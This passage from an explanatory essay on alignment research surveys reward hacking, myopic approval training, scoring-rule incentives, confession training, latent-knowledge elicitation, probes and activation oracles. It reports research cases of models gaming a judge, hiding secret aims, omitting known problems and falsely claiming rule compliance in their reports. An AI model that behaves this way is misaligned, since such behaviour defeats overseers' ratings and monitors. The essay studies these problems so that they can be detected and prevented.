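Reward hacking came back because the agent could still choose a first step that led the other model to an unwanted decision with a high score, even though it could no longer coordinate with its later self. The first step could earn approval without anyone understanding why it worked. Under ordinary foresight ratings, a rater would have had to see some merit in the step itself to approve it.

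Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The table applies their ranking to the hospital manager, starting with the safest way.

| How the manager decides whether to approve a step | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| She asks whether it would help her finish the job herself | She rejects good steps that she couldn't build on |
| She predicts how useful it will be if the agent carries on | The agent may persuade her of something false |
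| She asks a prediction market or a research team | They may foresee a good score without telling her it comes from a trick |
| She finishes the job herself in a simulation | The agent may steer her into completing a hack |
| She lets the agent finish the job in a simulation | Any hack that works in the simulation earns approval |
| She lets the agent finish the job in reality | This is the same as ordinary training |

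They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and used it in their main experiments.

A prediction market can mislead the manager even when its forecasts are accurate. Suppose she asks a market how many overdue patients the hospital's records will show after Plan A. If the reminder routine also counts those patients, traders who know this will correctly predict a count of zero. The manager then approves the plan because of that forecast. She needed to know why the count would fall, but the market price doesn't include the reason.

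### The opposite advice

Liang and colleagues instead recommend showing raters simulated outcomes before they rate, so the agent gains nothing by inflating their expectations. In the shopping experiments, this made the adviser much more honest.

In response to this proposal, Farquhar and colleagues classify the misleading adviser as a single-step problem and argue that hindsight ratings solve it but invite multi-step reward hacking. For future models with superhuman abilities, they think it would be safer to keep foresight ratings and deal with single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving the rater more help.

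Their loan experiment doesn't directly test the rival method, though. The model that finished the task read what the agent had written, and the final score rewarded decisions the researchers considered wrong. In the shopping study, by contrast, the simulator saw none of the conversation, and the customer learned whether the product had the feature she needed.

It is easy to keep an adviser's words from a simulator, because they don't change a television's resolution. But an agent that rewrites a hospital's software changes what the simulator has to predict, so the simulator must take those changes into account. The agent can then look for changes that produce good results in the simulation for bad reasons.

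The better method therefore depends on whether the rater's forecasts or the record of outcomes is more trustworthy. If the hospital reliably records missed check-ups, a hindsight rating would reveal the problem with Plan A, while MONA would reward the agent for proposing it. But if, early in a long project, the agent deletes the routine that counts overdue patients, a hindsight rating based on the later figures would reward the deletion. Under MONA, the deletion would earn only the approval the manager gave it at the time. She might still approve it as harmless tidying, but the misleading figures that followed would not increase the agent's reward.

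### The price of staying within the rater's foresight

A step is whatever the agent does between one rating and the next, so its size is partly the developer's choice. If the agent carried out Plan A's whole weekend of changes as one step, MONA would do nothing to prevent them. In the coding experiment, the agent could have cheated in a single step by writing a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The penalty for long programs, rather than MONA, discouraged this.

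Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the rater can judge accurately. They argue that a hack within one small step is usually easier to detect and prevent than one spread over many. Shorter steps require more ratings, though, and a very capable agent might need extremely short steps to be safe. Nobody knows how short.

Developers can let the agent explain each step before the rater judges it. She may then approve a good step she would otherwise have rejected, but explanations also give the agent more ways to mislead her.

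The other drawback is that the agent may miss good plans that nobody can recognise in advance. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. A rater judging the move beforehand would probably have marked it down, and Farquhar and colleagues say that such moves would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

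AlphaGo's developers could safely reward moves they didn't understand, because the rules of Go determine who has won. No such rule determines whether a hospital has done well, so if a strategy that nobody understands produces excellent figures, it may be brilliant or it may exploit a flaw in the figures.

Plan C is a milder case, because the agent could show the manager that the old database is sound. MONA permanently rules out only the plans whose merits the agent can't explain to her, or can't explain in the time she has.

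In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the day because developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking. That reason has since weakened. Rogero (2026) describes widespread cheating by recent models, both on tests and in ordinary use, in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. But nobody appears to have published a test of MONA on a larger language model, so it isn't known how much ability a leading agent would lose, or whether its raters could judge the steps well enough for it to learn the job.

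## Rewarding the agent for stating the consequences it expects

MONA still bases the reward on the manager's forecast, which would improve if the agent told her what consequences it expects from each plan. *Disclosure* means telling the rater these expected consequences. If the agent mentioned the reminder routine in its write-up for Plan A, the manager's rating would drop from 0.90 to about 0.30. The agent would lose about 0.60 of reward, so developers who want the agent to disclose have to make up that loss or keep the disclosure from affecting the rating.

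### How much an agent gains by exaggerating

Developers can wait for the result and reward the agent for accuracy. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula that scores a probability against the result so that an honest forecast has the best expected score. The Brier score is one. If the agent believes a plan has a chance p of succeeding and states q, its expected squared error is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

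which is smallest when q = p.

Now suppose the statement also influences the rating. The manager believes the agent and gives the plan a rating of q, and once the result is in, the developers subtract λ times the squared error. The agent's expected reward is

q − λ[p(1 − p) + (q − p)²]

A small increase in q adds the same amount to the rating, and adds 2λ(q − p) times that amount to the penalty. Exaggeration pays until the two are equal, at

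q = p + 1/(2λ)

or at q = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

| Penalty weight λ | What the agent states when p = 0.3 | It claims certainty for plans with p of at least | It would rather propose certain failure than a plan with p below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 (every plan) | never |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | never |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

If the agent's stated probability is below 1, a manager who knew λ could subtract the exaggeration, since it is the same for every such plan. Once the stated probability reaches 1, she can't recover the agent's actual estimate. With λ = 1, for example, the agent states a probability of 1 for both a coin toss and a sure thing.

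A heavier penalty makes the agent's statements more honest but distorts which plan it chooses, because the penalty punishes bad luck as well as exaggeration. With λ = 5, the agent gets a higher reward for proposing a plan that is certain to fail, and saying it will probably fail, than for proposing one with a 70% chance of success.

*Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards*, a method from Damani and colleagues at MIT, avoids both problems by rewarding the actual result instead of the stated forecast. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward as Y − (q − Y)², where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and q is the agent's stated chance of success. If the true chance is p, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)², so the agent does best by choosing the plan most likely to succeed and stating its chances honestly. This result depends on the scoring rule. With a logarithmic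 score, whose penalties have no limit, an honest agent would average −0.31 for a plan with a 30% chance of success, which is worse than the 0 it would get for certain failure.

The method suits tasks that a computer can check. With Plan A, it would involve the same long wait and unreliable records as any hindsight rating.

### Forecasts about plans that nobody carries out

The hospital will carry out only one plan, so nobody can score the agent's forecasts for the other two. An agent rewarded only for accuracy can take advantage of this even if it doesn't care which plan the hospital chooses.

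Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, recounts an example that Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2010. A decision maker chooses between two actions, one with a 50% chance of a good outcome and the other with a 25% chance. Her adviser's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. If the adviser is honest, she takes the better action and it scores −0.69 on average. If it claims that the better action has only a 20% chance, she takes the other one, whose result is easier to predict. The adviser's average score rises to −0.56, while her chance of a good outcome halves to 25%.

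Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if she always takes the action with the best forecast. A rule that rewards success more than failure can prevent it, as the MIT reward does, but then developers have to specify what success is. Hudson adds that such a rule can also fail when outcomes change what the decision maker wants, as the paperclip advertisement did.

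*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives a similar example about a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays the expert for improving the forecast of whichever it builds. If the expert tells the truth, the company builds wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the expert tells the truth about solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company builds solar and the expert earns 2/9 on average for correcting the solar forecast.

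Chen and colleagues prove that honesty can be restored if every action has some chance of being chosen and the score is divided by that chance. The hospital might choose Plan C with a probability of 98% and each of the others with 1%. If it chose Plan A, the developers would multiply the agent's score for that forecast by 100. On average, every forecast would then count as much as if the hospital had carried out all three plans. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if the assistant might mark any one and gives proportionately more weight to those less likely to be marked.

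With random choice, the hospital would have to carry out Plan A one time in a hundred, even after reading that it would harm patients. Hudson points out that people often can't commit themselves to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. Lowering the chance to one in a million makes the harm rarer, but developers would then need about a million decisions to see a single result. Random choice is practical when actions are easy to reverse or a good simulation exists, but it is least practical for dangerous plans, where an honest warning matters most.

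Developers can also score the agent on something they will observe whatever the manager decides. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists this as one of several ways around the problem. For example, developers will find out either way whether the old code sends reminders, but not necessarily how many patients would miss a check-up without them.

### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson proposes scoring two forecasters against each other, so that each earns its own accuracy score minus its rival's. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the manager toward a predictable plan, because a plan that is easier to forecast raises the rival's accuracy score just as much.

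In Othman and Sandholm's example, suppose that both forecasters claim the better action has a 20% chance, and that the decision maker goes by the higher of the two forecasts for each action. If either forecaster switches to the honest 50%, the decision maker takes the better action, and the honest forecaster's expected squared error is 0.09 lower than its rival's, so the shared lie is not stable. Hudson proves that in any equilibrium, where neither forecaster can gain by changing its answer, the decision maker ends up with the action she would most prefer, without having to choose at random. The main proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, but two copies of a language model don't know them.

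Both forecasters must also have nothing to gain from the decision. An agent that earns reward when the manager approves its plan doesn't meet that condition. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), Craig Boutilier studied experts who have a stake in the decision and suggested compensating them for what they lose when it goes against them. At the hospital, an agent whose warning leads the manager to reject Plan A would still get the reward it would have had for an approval. But the agent would then no longer learn from the rating which plans to propose, so developers would need another signal for that. Boutilier's model also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event the expert is forecasting, whereas the choice of plan determines what happens to the patients.

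Real decisions also have too many consequences for anyone to read a probability for each. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) extends Hudson's scheme to simplified forecasts. A second forecaster can respond to the first with its own simplified forecast, and the scheme scales the second forecaster's score so that it would lose more by lying than it could gain by changing the decision. If the first forecast covered only the cost of Plan A, the second might cover missed check-ups. This at least gives the second forecaster a reason to raise what the first left out.

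### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can also change the event it describes. Suppose the agent states the chance that Plan B will finish on time. If it states less than 50%, the manager moves staff to other projects and the true chance drops to 5%. If it states more, she keeps the staff and the true chance is 80%. A forecast of either 5% or 80% is correct once the agent has stated it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, calls such a forecast a fixed point.

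The expected squared error is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05, for the pessimistic forecast and 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, for the optimistic one, so an agent rewarded for accuracy does better by making the project fail.

The best-scoring forecast can be inaccurate. Suppose people work harder on projects they believe in, so the chance of finishing on time is 20% plus 0.6 times whatever chance the agent states. The only accurate forecast is 50%, which has an expected squared error of 0.25. If the agent states 100%, the chance rises to 80% and the expected squared error falls to 0.20, although the forecast is 20 points too high.

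Training on questions about past events doesn't reward this kind of influence, since the agent can't change what has already happened. Hudson worries that a model trained that way might later learn or work out that its forecasts now affect results, and then choose forecasts by their expected score.

One remedy is to make the manager's response part of the question by asking for a separate forecast for each response she could make, such as 80% if she keeps the staff and 5% if she moves them. But she will respond in only one way, so the other forecasts again can't be scored, and something like Hudson's paired forecasters is needed. In a toy environment, Hudson found that training on the competitive score made forecasts more accurate and decisions better. This training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, faster and more completely than taking away the incentive did.

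*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes that the predictor report a set of answers when several would be self-fulfilling. A manager who saw both 5% and 80% would realise that the result depended on her. The proposal builds on proofs from 1954, by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and by Herbert Simon, that a public prediction can account for its own effect and still come true. When the forecast has no effect on the event, the set contains just the usual single number. Scoring rules don't easily reward an honest set, so it isn't clear how to train a model to give one.

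### What the agent leaves out

A scoring rule can only score answers to questions somebody asked. The agent could give an honest probability that Plan A will finish by Monday and never mention the reminders. Economists have two well-known results about withholding information this way, and they have opposite implications.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed an adviser who can claim anything without penalty and whose claims cannot be checked. In their best-known example, put in hospital terms, a plan's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The manager wants to rate the plan at its true value, and the agent wants her to rate it 0.1 higher. She knows this and allows for it. Precise claims are then worthless, because the agent would exaggerate every one of them. It can usefully tell her at most whether the value is above or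 below 0.3, and she rates the plan 0.65 if above and 0.15 if below. If the plan is worth exactly 0.3, the agent would like a rating of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. It prefers the lower rating for any plan worth less than 0.3 and the higher rating for any plan worth more, so it has no reason to misreport.

The agent can convey up to seven different messages if its bias is 0.01, but none if its bias is 0.25 or more. An agent trained only on ratings wants the highest rating however good or bad the plan is, so a manager who understood its incentives would learn nothing from claims she couldn't check.

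Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) covers claims that can be proved. The seller in his model can withhold facts but can't fake them, and a sceptical buyer assumes the worst about anything missing. Suppose a plan will cause 0, 60, 120 or 180 missed check-ups a year, each equally likely, and the agent can prove the figure or say nothing. If the manager takes silence to mean the average, 90, the agent will prove the figure when it is 0 or 60. Silence then means 120 or 180, so the agent will prove 120 too. The agent now stays silent only when the figure is 180, so the manager can infer 180 from silence.

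The argument depends on the manager knowing that the agent has the figure. Suppose one old system in ten contains a forgotten routine whose loss would cause 180 missed check-ups, and nobody can prove that a system doesn't contain one. Agents will then stay silent whether or not they found such a routine. Even a manager who knew those odds would expect only 18 missed check-ups, and the manager in the example has never thought about reminders. She could get closer to Milgrom's case by requiring agents to prove their answers to a standard list of questions, such as what each routine in the old system does.

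### Paying for explanations and punishing silence

Paul Christiano considered rewarding an agent with the overseer's rating plus a bonus for how informative its explanation was. The scheme fails when an honest explanation lowers the rating. An agent that explains Plan A gets 0.30 plus the bonus, while one that keeps quiet gets 0.90, so the agent does better by keeping quiet unless the bonus exceeds 0.60. A bonus that large could lead the agent to propose plans because they are easy to explain rather than because they are good.

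Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* proposes that the overseer rate each action before reading its explanation, but use every explanation she has read before, and that the bonus reward only information that is new to her. The first agent to propose Plan A with a full explanation would earn 0.90 and the bonus. The manager could still reject the plan after reading the explanation, since the reward doesn't depend on whether the hospital goes ahead. The next time an agent proposes such a plan, she would know about forgotten routines and rate it 0.30.

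Saunders notes that this works only if explanations generalise. An explanation of one line of one hospital's code wouldn't help the rater judge the next system. Agents may also learn to exploit a flaw well before they can explain it. Explaining is harder to learn because each kind of explanation earns its full reward only once.

Saunders's other proposal, *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, makes the penalty for concealment inversely proportional to the chance of catching it. Jeremy Bentham argued the same about criminal punishment in 1789. Suppose the hospital has experts examine a random part of the old code, which gives them a 1% chance of finding the reminder routine. Keeping quiet gains the agent 0.60, so a penalty of 60 cancels that gain on average. The method needs only a nonzero chance of detection, and underestimating that chance still deters known violations.

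But the penalty also affects an agent that isn't sure whether it is breaking the rule. In Saunders's example, an agent writing literary criticism chooses an obscure blog post as its subject to avoid accidentally repeating one of the many books on Shakespeare. An unsure agent also gains by choosing actions whose faults, if any, would be hard to find. Hochberg (2026) reaches a related conclusion in *Fixed or just hidden?*, using a mathematical model in which penalties for detected cheating can favour concealment, while rewards for honest reports sometimes displace it. Saunders also assumes that the agent understands the reward scheme. An agent that learns only from experience might never encounter a one-in-a-million penalty during training.

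### Models trained to forecast

Language models learn to forecast when developers score their predictions against results. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model with 14 billion parameters whose reward was the negative of its squared error. One version of the training penalized a missing answer by 0.25. An honest probability never has a higher expected error than that, so the model could not improve its expected reward by not answering. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), one model of this size matched the reported accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened.

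*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained versions of a model with different scoring rules and tested them on 965 new questions. Every version had a lower Brier score and lower calibration error than the original model. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained an agent on live questions as they resolved and reports gains over eight consecutive days. *AlphaBet* (2026) has the agent forecast the same event on several dates and proves that, with a strictly proper score, honest forecasts still maximise the total reward.

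Rewarding a model for a low squared error can also teach it to hedge. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 questions, each requiring a written answer and a confidence level. When confidence was low, the squared error, or Brier score, was almost the same whether the answer was right or wrong, so the reward gave little incentive to find the right answer. Adding a reward for correct answers raised accuracy without worsening the Brier score, and the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time.

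All these questions concern events outside the model's control. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* trained an agent to predict its own success at simulated household chores. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many chores as before. The agent became better at recognising which chores it would fail, but it still had trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same chore. In a simulated web shop, six scoring formulas gave similar results, including one that isn't proper. The agent's reward for the chore depended on whether it succeeded, not on how confident it sounded, so it lost nothing by admitting doubt.

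### Models trained to admit faults

OpenAI has trained models to write a "confession" after their main answer, in which they list what the answer should have achieved and report whether it did. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this setup to a tip line where a model can turn itself in and still keep the reward from its misbehaviour.

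Barak and colleagues tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and it learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting such failures in the answers. The same judge also graded the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. They think this is because an honest confession is easy to write, and easy to check once it has pointed out the fault.

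That explanation fits faults that have already happened. If Plan A's agent admitted that it had never read part of the old code, somebody could check the log, but there is no such evidence for a warning about next year's missed check-ups. Barak and colleagues also found that confessions fail more often when the model was confused than when it misbehaved on purpose, and they say a model may not confess to things nobody thought to ask about.

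Honesty about small matters can carry over to larger ones. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it was asked whether its last answer was true and replied honestly. They then gave it long tasks with an aim it was told to keep secret, such as booking only American Airlines flights despite the cost. Before the training, it always denied having a secret aim. Afterwards, its answers to direct questions showed almost perfectly whether it had one (its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.98 out of 1). Further questions drew out between 28% and 100% of an aim's details, depending on the task. The model pursued the aims as successfully as before. However, it was under pressure to conceal them only because of its instructions, and it lost no reward by confessing.

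Asking models for disclosure without training them to give it has had mixed results. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 100 logs in which an important database query had never returned, and asked a question that only the missing data could answer. The model left out the problem in 73% of its answers. Adding "Be honest in your response" cut that to 9%, though most of the answers still used the old data and just added a caveat. Rocchia also asked for a structured record with a section for unresolved issues. In about 70% of those records, the model wrote that nothing was unresolved, even though it had recognised the gap in all the logs when asked directly.

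Agents can also mention what they did without making clear why it matters. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined the final reports of 11 models after 177 rule violations. Only two reports left the violation out. Sixty falsely claimed that the agent had followed the rules, and another 49 described the action without calling it a violation. The models differed widely, with Gemma 4 26B falsely claiming compliance in 12 of 20 reports and Qwen 3.8 27B in none of 10.

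### Warnings before the action

For the hospital, the most useful disclosure would be a list of expected side effects that the manager could read before approving a plan. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a model to write one. The closest evidence is from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), in which people decided whether to approve an AI agent's actions. They approved fewer unsafe actions when they could see the relevant history, and fewer still when a monitoring system also stated the consequence, though the size of that second reduction is very uncertain. The monitoring system wrote those summaries, not the agent, and the researchers haven't yet tested whether people would notice a wrong one.

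The training experiments rewarded models for accurate forecasts and honest admissions, but an honest answer never reduced the model's other reward, so they also can't show whether models would stay accurate if it did. Developers could test the exaggeration formula by training several copies of an agent to propose plans and state their chances of success. Each copy's reward would be its stated chance minus λ times the squared error, with a different λ for each copy. If training finds the reward-maximising answer, the copy with λ = 1 should learn to say 80% about plans that succeed 30% of the time, and the copy with λ = 5 should learn to say 40%.

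## Finding out what the agent expects when it does not say

An agent has little reason to volunteer a warning that lowers its rating, so developers might try to learn what it expects without relying on its reports. The model may already contain this information, because if it predicts a result correctly, it has probably represented something about what causes that result. The best-known account of how to extract such latent knowledge is the 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, which uses the example of a guarded vault.

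### What the camera leaves out

The vault's owner chooses among sequences of actions by watching a predicted camera video of each one. Suppose that under one sequence a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the lens, and the picture later tears. A predictor that correctly forecasts the tear and the empty pedestal behind it has almost certainly represented that the diamond is gone. But if the owner's video stops before the tear, the diamond looks safe to her. Christiano and colleagues want her to be able to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there.

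The hospital manager has the same problem if the reminder routine also counts overdue patients. An accurate forecast that the count will fall to zero after Plan A looks like good news, so she needs to ask why it will fall.

### Two reporters that pass the same test

The obvious method is to give the predictor a second output, called a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in words. Nobody can reliably label the hard cases, so developers would train the reporter on easy ones, in which a weak AI system runs the vault and people can see what happened. They would hope that its answers stay truthful in the hard cases.

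Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* finds the diamond in the predictor's model of the world and reports where it is. The *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the actions and the video. In the easy cases the person is right, so the answers match. When the thief leaves a convincing picture, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. If the hospital manager asked why the count of overdue patients fell to zero, the translator would answer that nothing counts them any more, while the simulator would say that they have all had their check-ups.

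Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 training questions, a perfect translator loses marks on those 100, while a perfect simulator repeats the mistakes and loses none. A manager who consulted a simulator would only get her own forecast back.

Christiano and colleagues propose a series of fixes and look for a counterexample to each. In one fix, a human operator runs the vault and tries to fool the people watching. The operator knows what really happened, so the labels are right even when the observers are wrong. For example, if the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, the operator might exploit number 9 while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer then gets the answer wrong, so training favours the translator.

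The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a much more thorough observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter agrees with the operator's labels as often as the translator does, so training no longer favours the translator. But a more capable AI system might attack the camera using a fact about transistors that no person knows. The thorough observer would miss that attack, so the reporter would miss it too.

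Another fix is to penalise complicated reporters, since the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning while the translator only has to find the diamond. This fails if the predictor's model of the world is large and strange enough. For example, if it tracks individual atoms, recognising a diamond among them could take a more complicated reporter than imitating a person would.

These counterexamples describe worst cases, and real models might be easier to work with. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case. Later experiments are not very reassuring. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that train a model without labels or with labels for easy questions only. No method did reliably well on the datasets they built around three realistic difficulties.

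### Probes

A language model works by passing long lists of numbers, called *activations*, through many layers of calculation. A *probe* is a small formula that estimates one fact from those numbers. If h is the list at some point in the calculation, a simple probe computes

P(the fact is true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w gives each number in the list a weight and b is a constant. Developers record activations in cases where they know the answer, then adjust w and b until the probabilities fit.

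Probes can find information that a model doesn't report. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that Yuan and colleagues found that a linear probe trained on a model's activations could predict whether an answer was correct, while the model's written confidence gave almost no information about correctness.

The manager would have trouble using a probe, though. Each probe detects only one thing, so somebody has to think of missed check-ups before training a probe for them. Training it also requires many earlier plans with known results. If developers used managers' opinions as labels instead, the probe might find the part of the model that represents what a manager would think, which is the human simulator problem again. Even a probe that works shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the agent uses it when choosing a plan.

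### Asking the model to find its own faults

Developers can also show a model its own work and ask what is wrong with it. The answer is in words, and nobody has to train a new formula for each question. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. They also compared how well models could recognise poor work with how well they could describe its faults, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they can't or don't put into a critique.

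*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) measured a similar gap in a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers collected cases in which the model flattered a user, lied under pressure, cheated on a coding task or otherwise misbehaved, along with cases in which it didn't. They scored each detection method by the probability that it rated a bad case more suspicious than a harmless one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

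| Way of detecting misbehaviour | Average score over five tests |
|---|---|
| Asking the model about its own conduct | 0.776 |
| Asking a more capable model to read the transcript | 0.828 |
| Asking the model after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| Asking a trained observer inside the same model | 0.907 |

The observer is a separate role, like "user" and "assistant" in a conversation. It runs on the same network as the assistant, and the researchers trained it only to answer questions accurately about what the assistant had done and what it would do next. Two larger models trained on the same data, but without access to the assistant's network, scored only 0.684 and 0.647, so the observer seems to draw on something that isn't in the transcript.

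Training the observer also changed the assistant. The score from questioning the assistant directly rose from 0.776 to 0.892. The researchers offer several explanations, including that the ability to report on itself carried over from one role to the other, but their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

All the scores come from questions with two possible answers, and the coding test had only 40 cases. The researchers didn't measure how accurate the observer is on open-ended questions. A manager who asks what could go wrong with Plan A needs an open-ended answer, because she doesn't know there is a reminder routine to ask about.

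### Models that describe another model's activations

An *activation oracle* is a model that takes another model's activations and a question, and answers in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples. The training tasks were to answer questions about instructions the other model had received, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and give the words that came just before or after the recorded activations. Unlike a probe, an oracle can try to answer questions it was not trained on.

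An activation oracle can also be wrong without any sign of doubt. Karvonen and colleagues found that theirs often guessed wrong because they hadn't trained it to express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that answers were often too vague to disprove, and that the oracles gave confident but invented details when asked for specifics. Many apparent successes came from paraphrasing text near the activations, which a person could have read directly.

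An oracle can also miss information that is present in the agent's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles that developed blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes what the activations contain from what an oracle can put into words. The agent may therefore have represented a danger even if the oracle doesn't mention it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train models to explain activations without using questions and answers. One model turns an activation into a short text, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the text has to carry information about the original. The rebuilt activations captured 60% to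 80% of the variation in the originals.

The reward doesn't require every statement in the description to be true. For example, a description of a passage about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust claims more when they recur across neighbouring words.

### Models with known secrets

These methods are hard to test unless somebody already knows what the model is hiding. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models to keep three kinds of secret. One model gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never said it. Another followed coded instructions without revealing what they were. A third gave advice suited to the user's gender while denying that it knew the gender. A smaller model, acting as auditor, then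 tried to guess each secret.

In the most effective method, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. The auditor then identified the coded instructions and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. The method mostly failed to reveal the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that word.

Tools that read activations also helped the auditor, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, and then its activations may contain no trace of the secret. Likewise, when someone records the hospital agent's activations, the agent may not be working out what will happen to patients. The recording then won't contain a forecast, even if the agent could easily produce one.

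Karvonen and colleagues tried their oracles on the same kinds of model. The oracles recovered 59% of the coded instructions and 21% of the secret words, compared with 52% and 4% for the best earlier tool that reads activations. In another test, the researchers trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave the oracle the activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. It correctly answered questions such as what the person's favourite food was about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

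These tests are easier than the manager's problem in one important way, because Cywiński and colleagues told the auditor what kind of secret to look for, while the manager has no idea that the agent knows anything about reminders.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A rater, or another model acting as a monitor, can read this text and look for consequences that the final answer omits. While comparing the three plans, for example, the agent might write that Plan A stops the reminders, even if its proposal to the manager leaves this out. Reading the reasoning is the easiest way for a rater to get an explanation she can follow. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

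### Present secrets and future events

None of these experiments recovers a model's unreported forecast of events in the world. The secret word, the coded instruction and the user's gender were all fixed before anyone recorded an activation, and whether the model cheated on a coding task is also a fact about the past.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer in a test with a poem. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a first line that ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, the description of its activations already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted the edited text back into an activation and used it to alter the model's calculations. The new line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, so the description had picked up something that influenced what the model wrote. But a model can foresee its own next line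 much more easily than a patient's missed check-up, because it writes the line itself.

A separate toy test used the same technique to change which responses the model expected to earn a reward. That expectation is about a consequence of the model's own action, though the consequence is a grade.

The observer in Qwen3.6-27B also answers questions about the future, but only about what the assistant will do. Part of its training was to estimate how likely the assistant was to show some behaviour if the prompt changed in a particular way, with a Brier score rewarding accurate probabilities. Under Plan B, an accurate observer could help the manager by predicting how carefully the agent will later merge duplicate patient entries.

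Recovered forecasts are harder to score than recovered secrets because what happens may differ from what the model expected. Developers could test recovery methods by recording a model's honest probabilities for a set of future events, training it to state different ones, and checking whether a probe or an oracle recovers the originals. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

### When there is no forecast to find

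All these methods assume that when an agent acts as if it foresaw a consequence, it has represented that consequence somewhere. It may instead have picked up a habit. Suppose that over thousands of training projects, agents that deleted small, old routines got slightly higher ratings, because the new systems then produced fewer error messages in the first week. Training would make such deletions more common. The agent would seem to be planning to keep error messages low in the first week, but it need not represent the error messages, the ratings or the patients.

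The model in Farquhar and colleagues' coding experiment may have written trivial tests out of habit. The later reward for passing them made such tests more likely whether or not the model expected to benefit. A model that planned to cheat and one that had merely drifted into writing easy tests could produce the same result.

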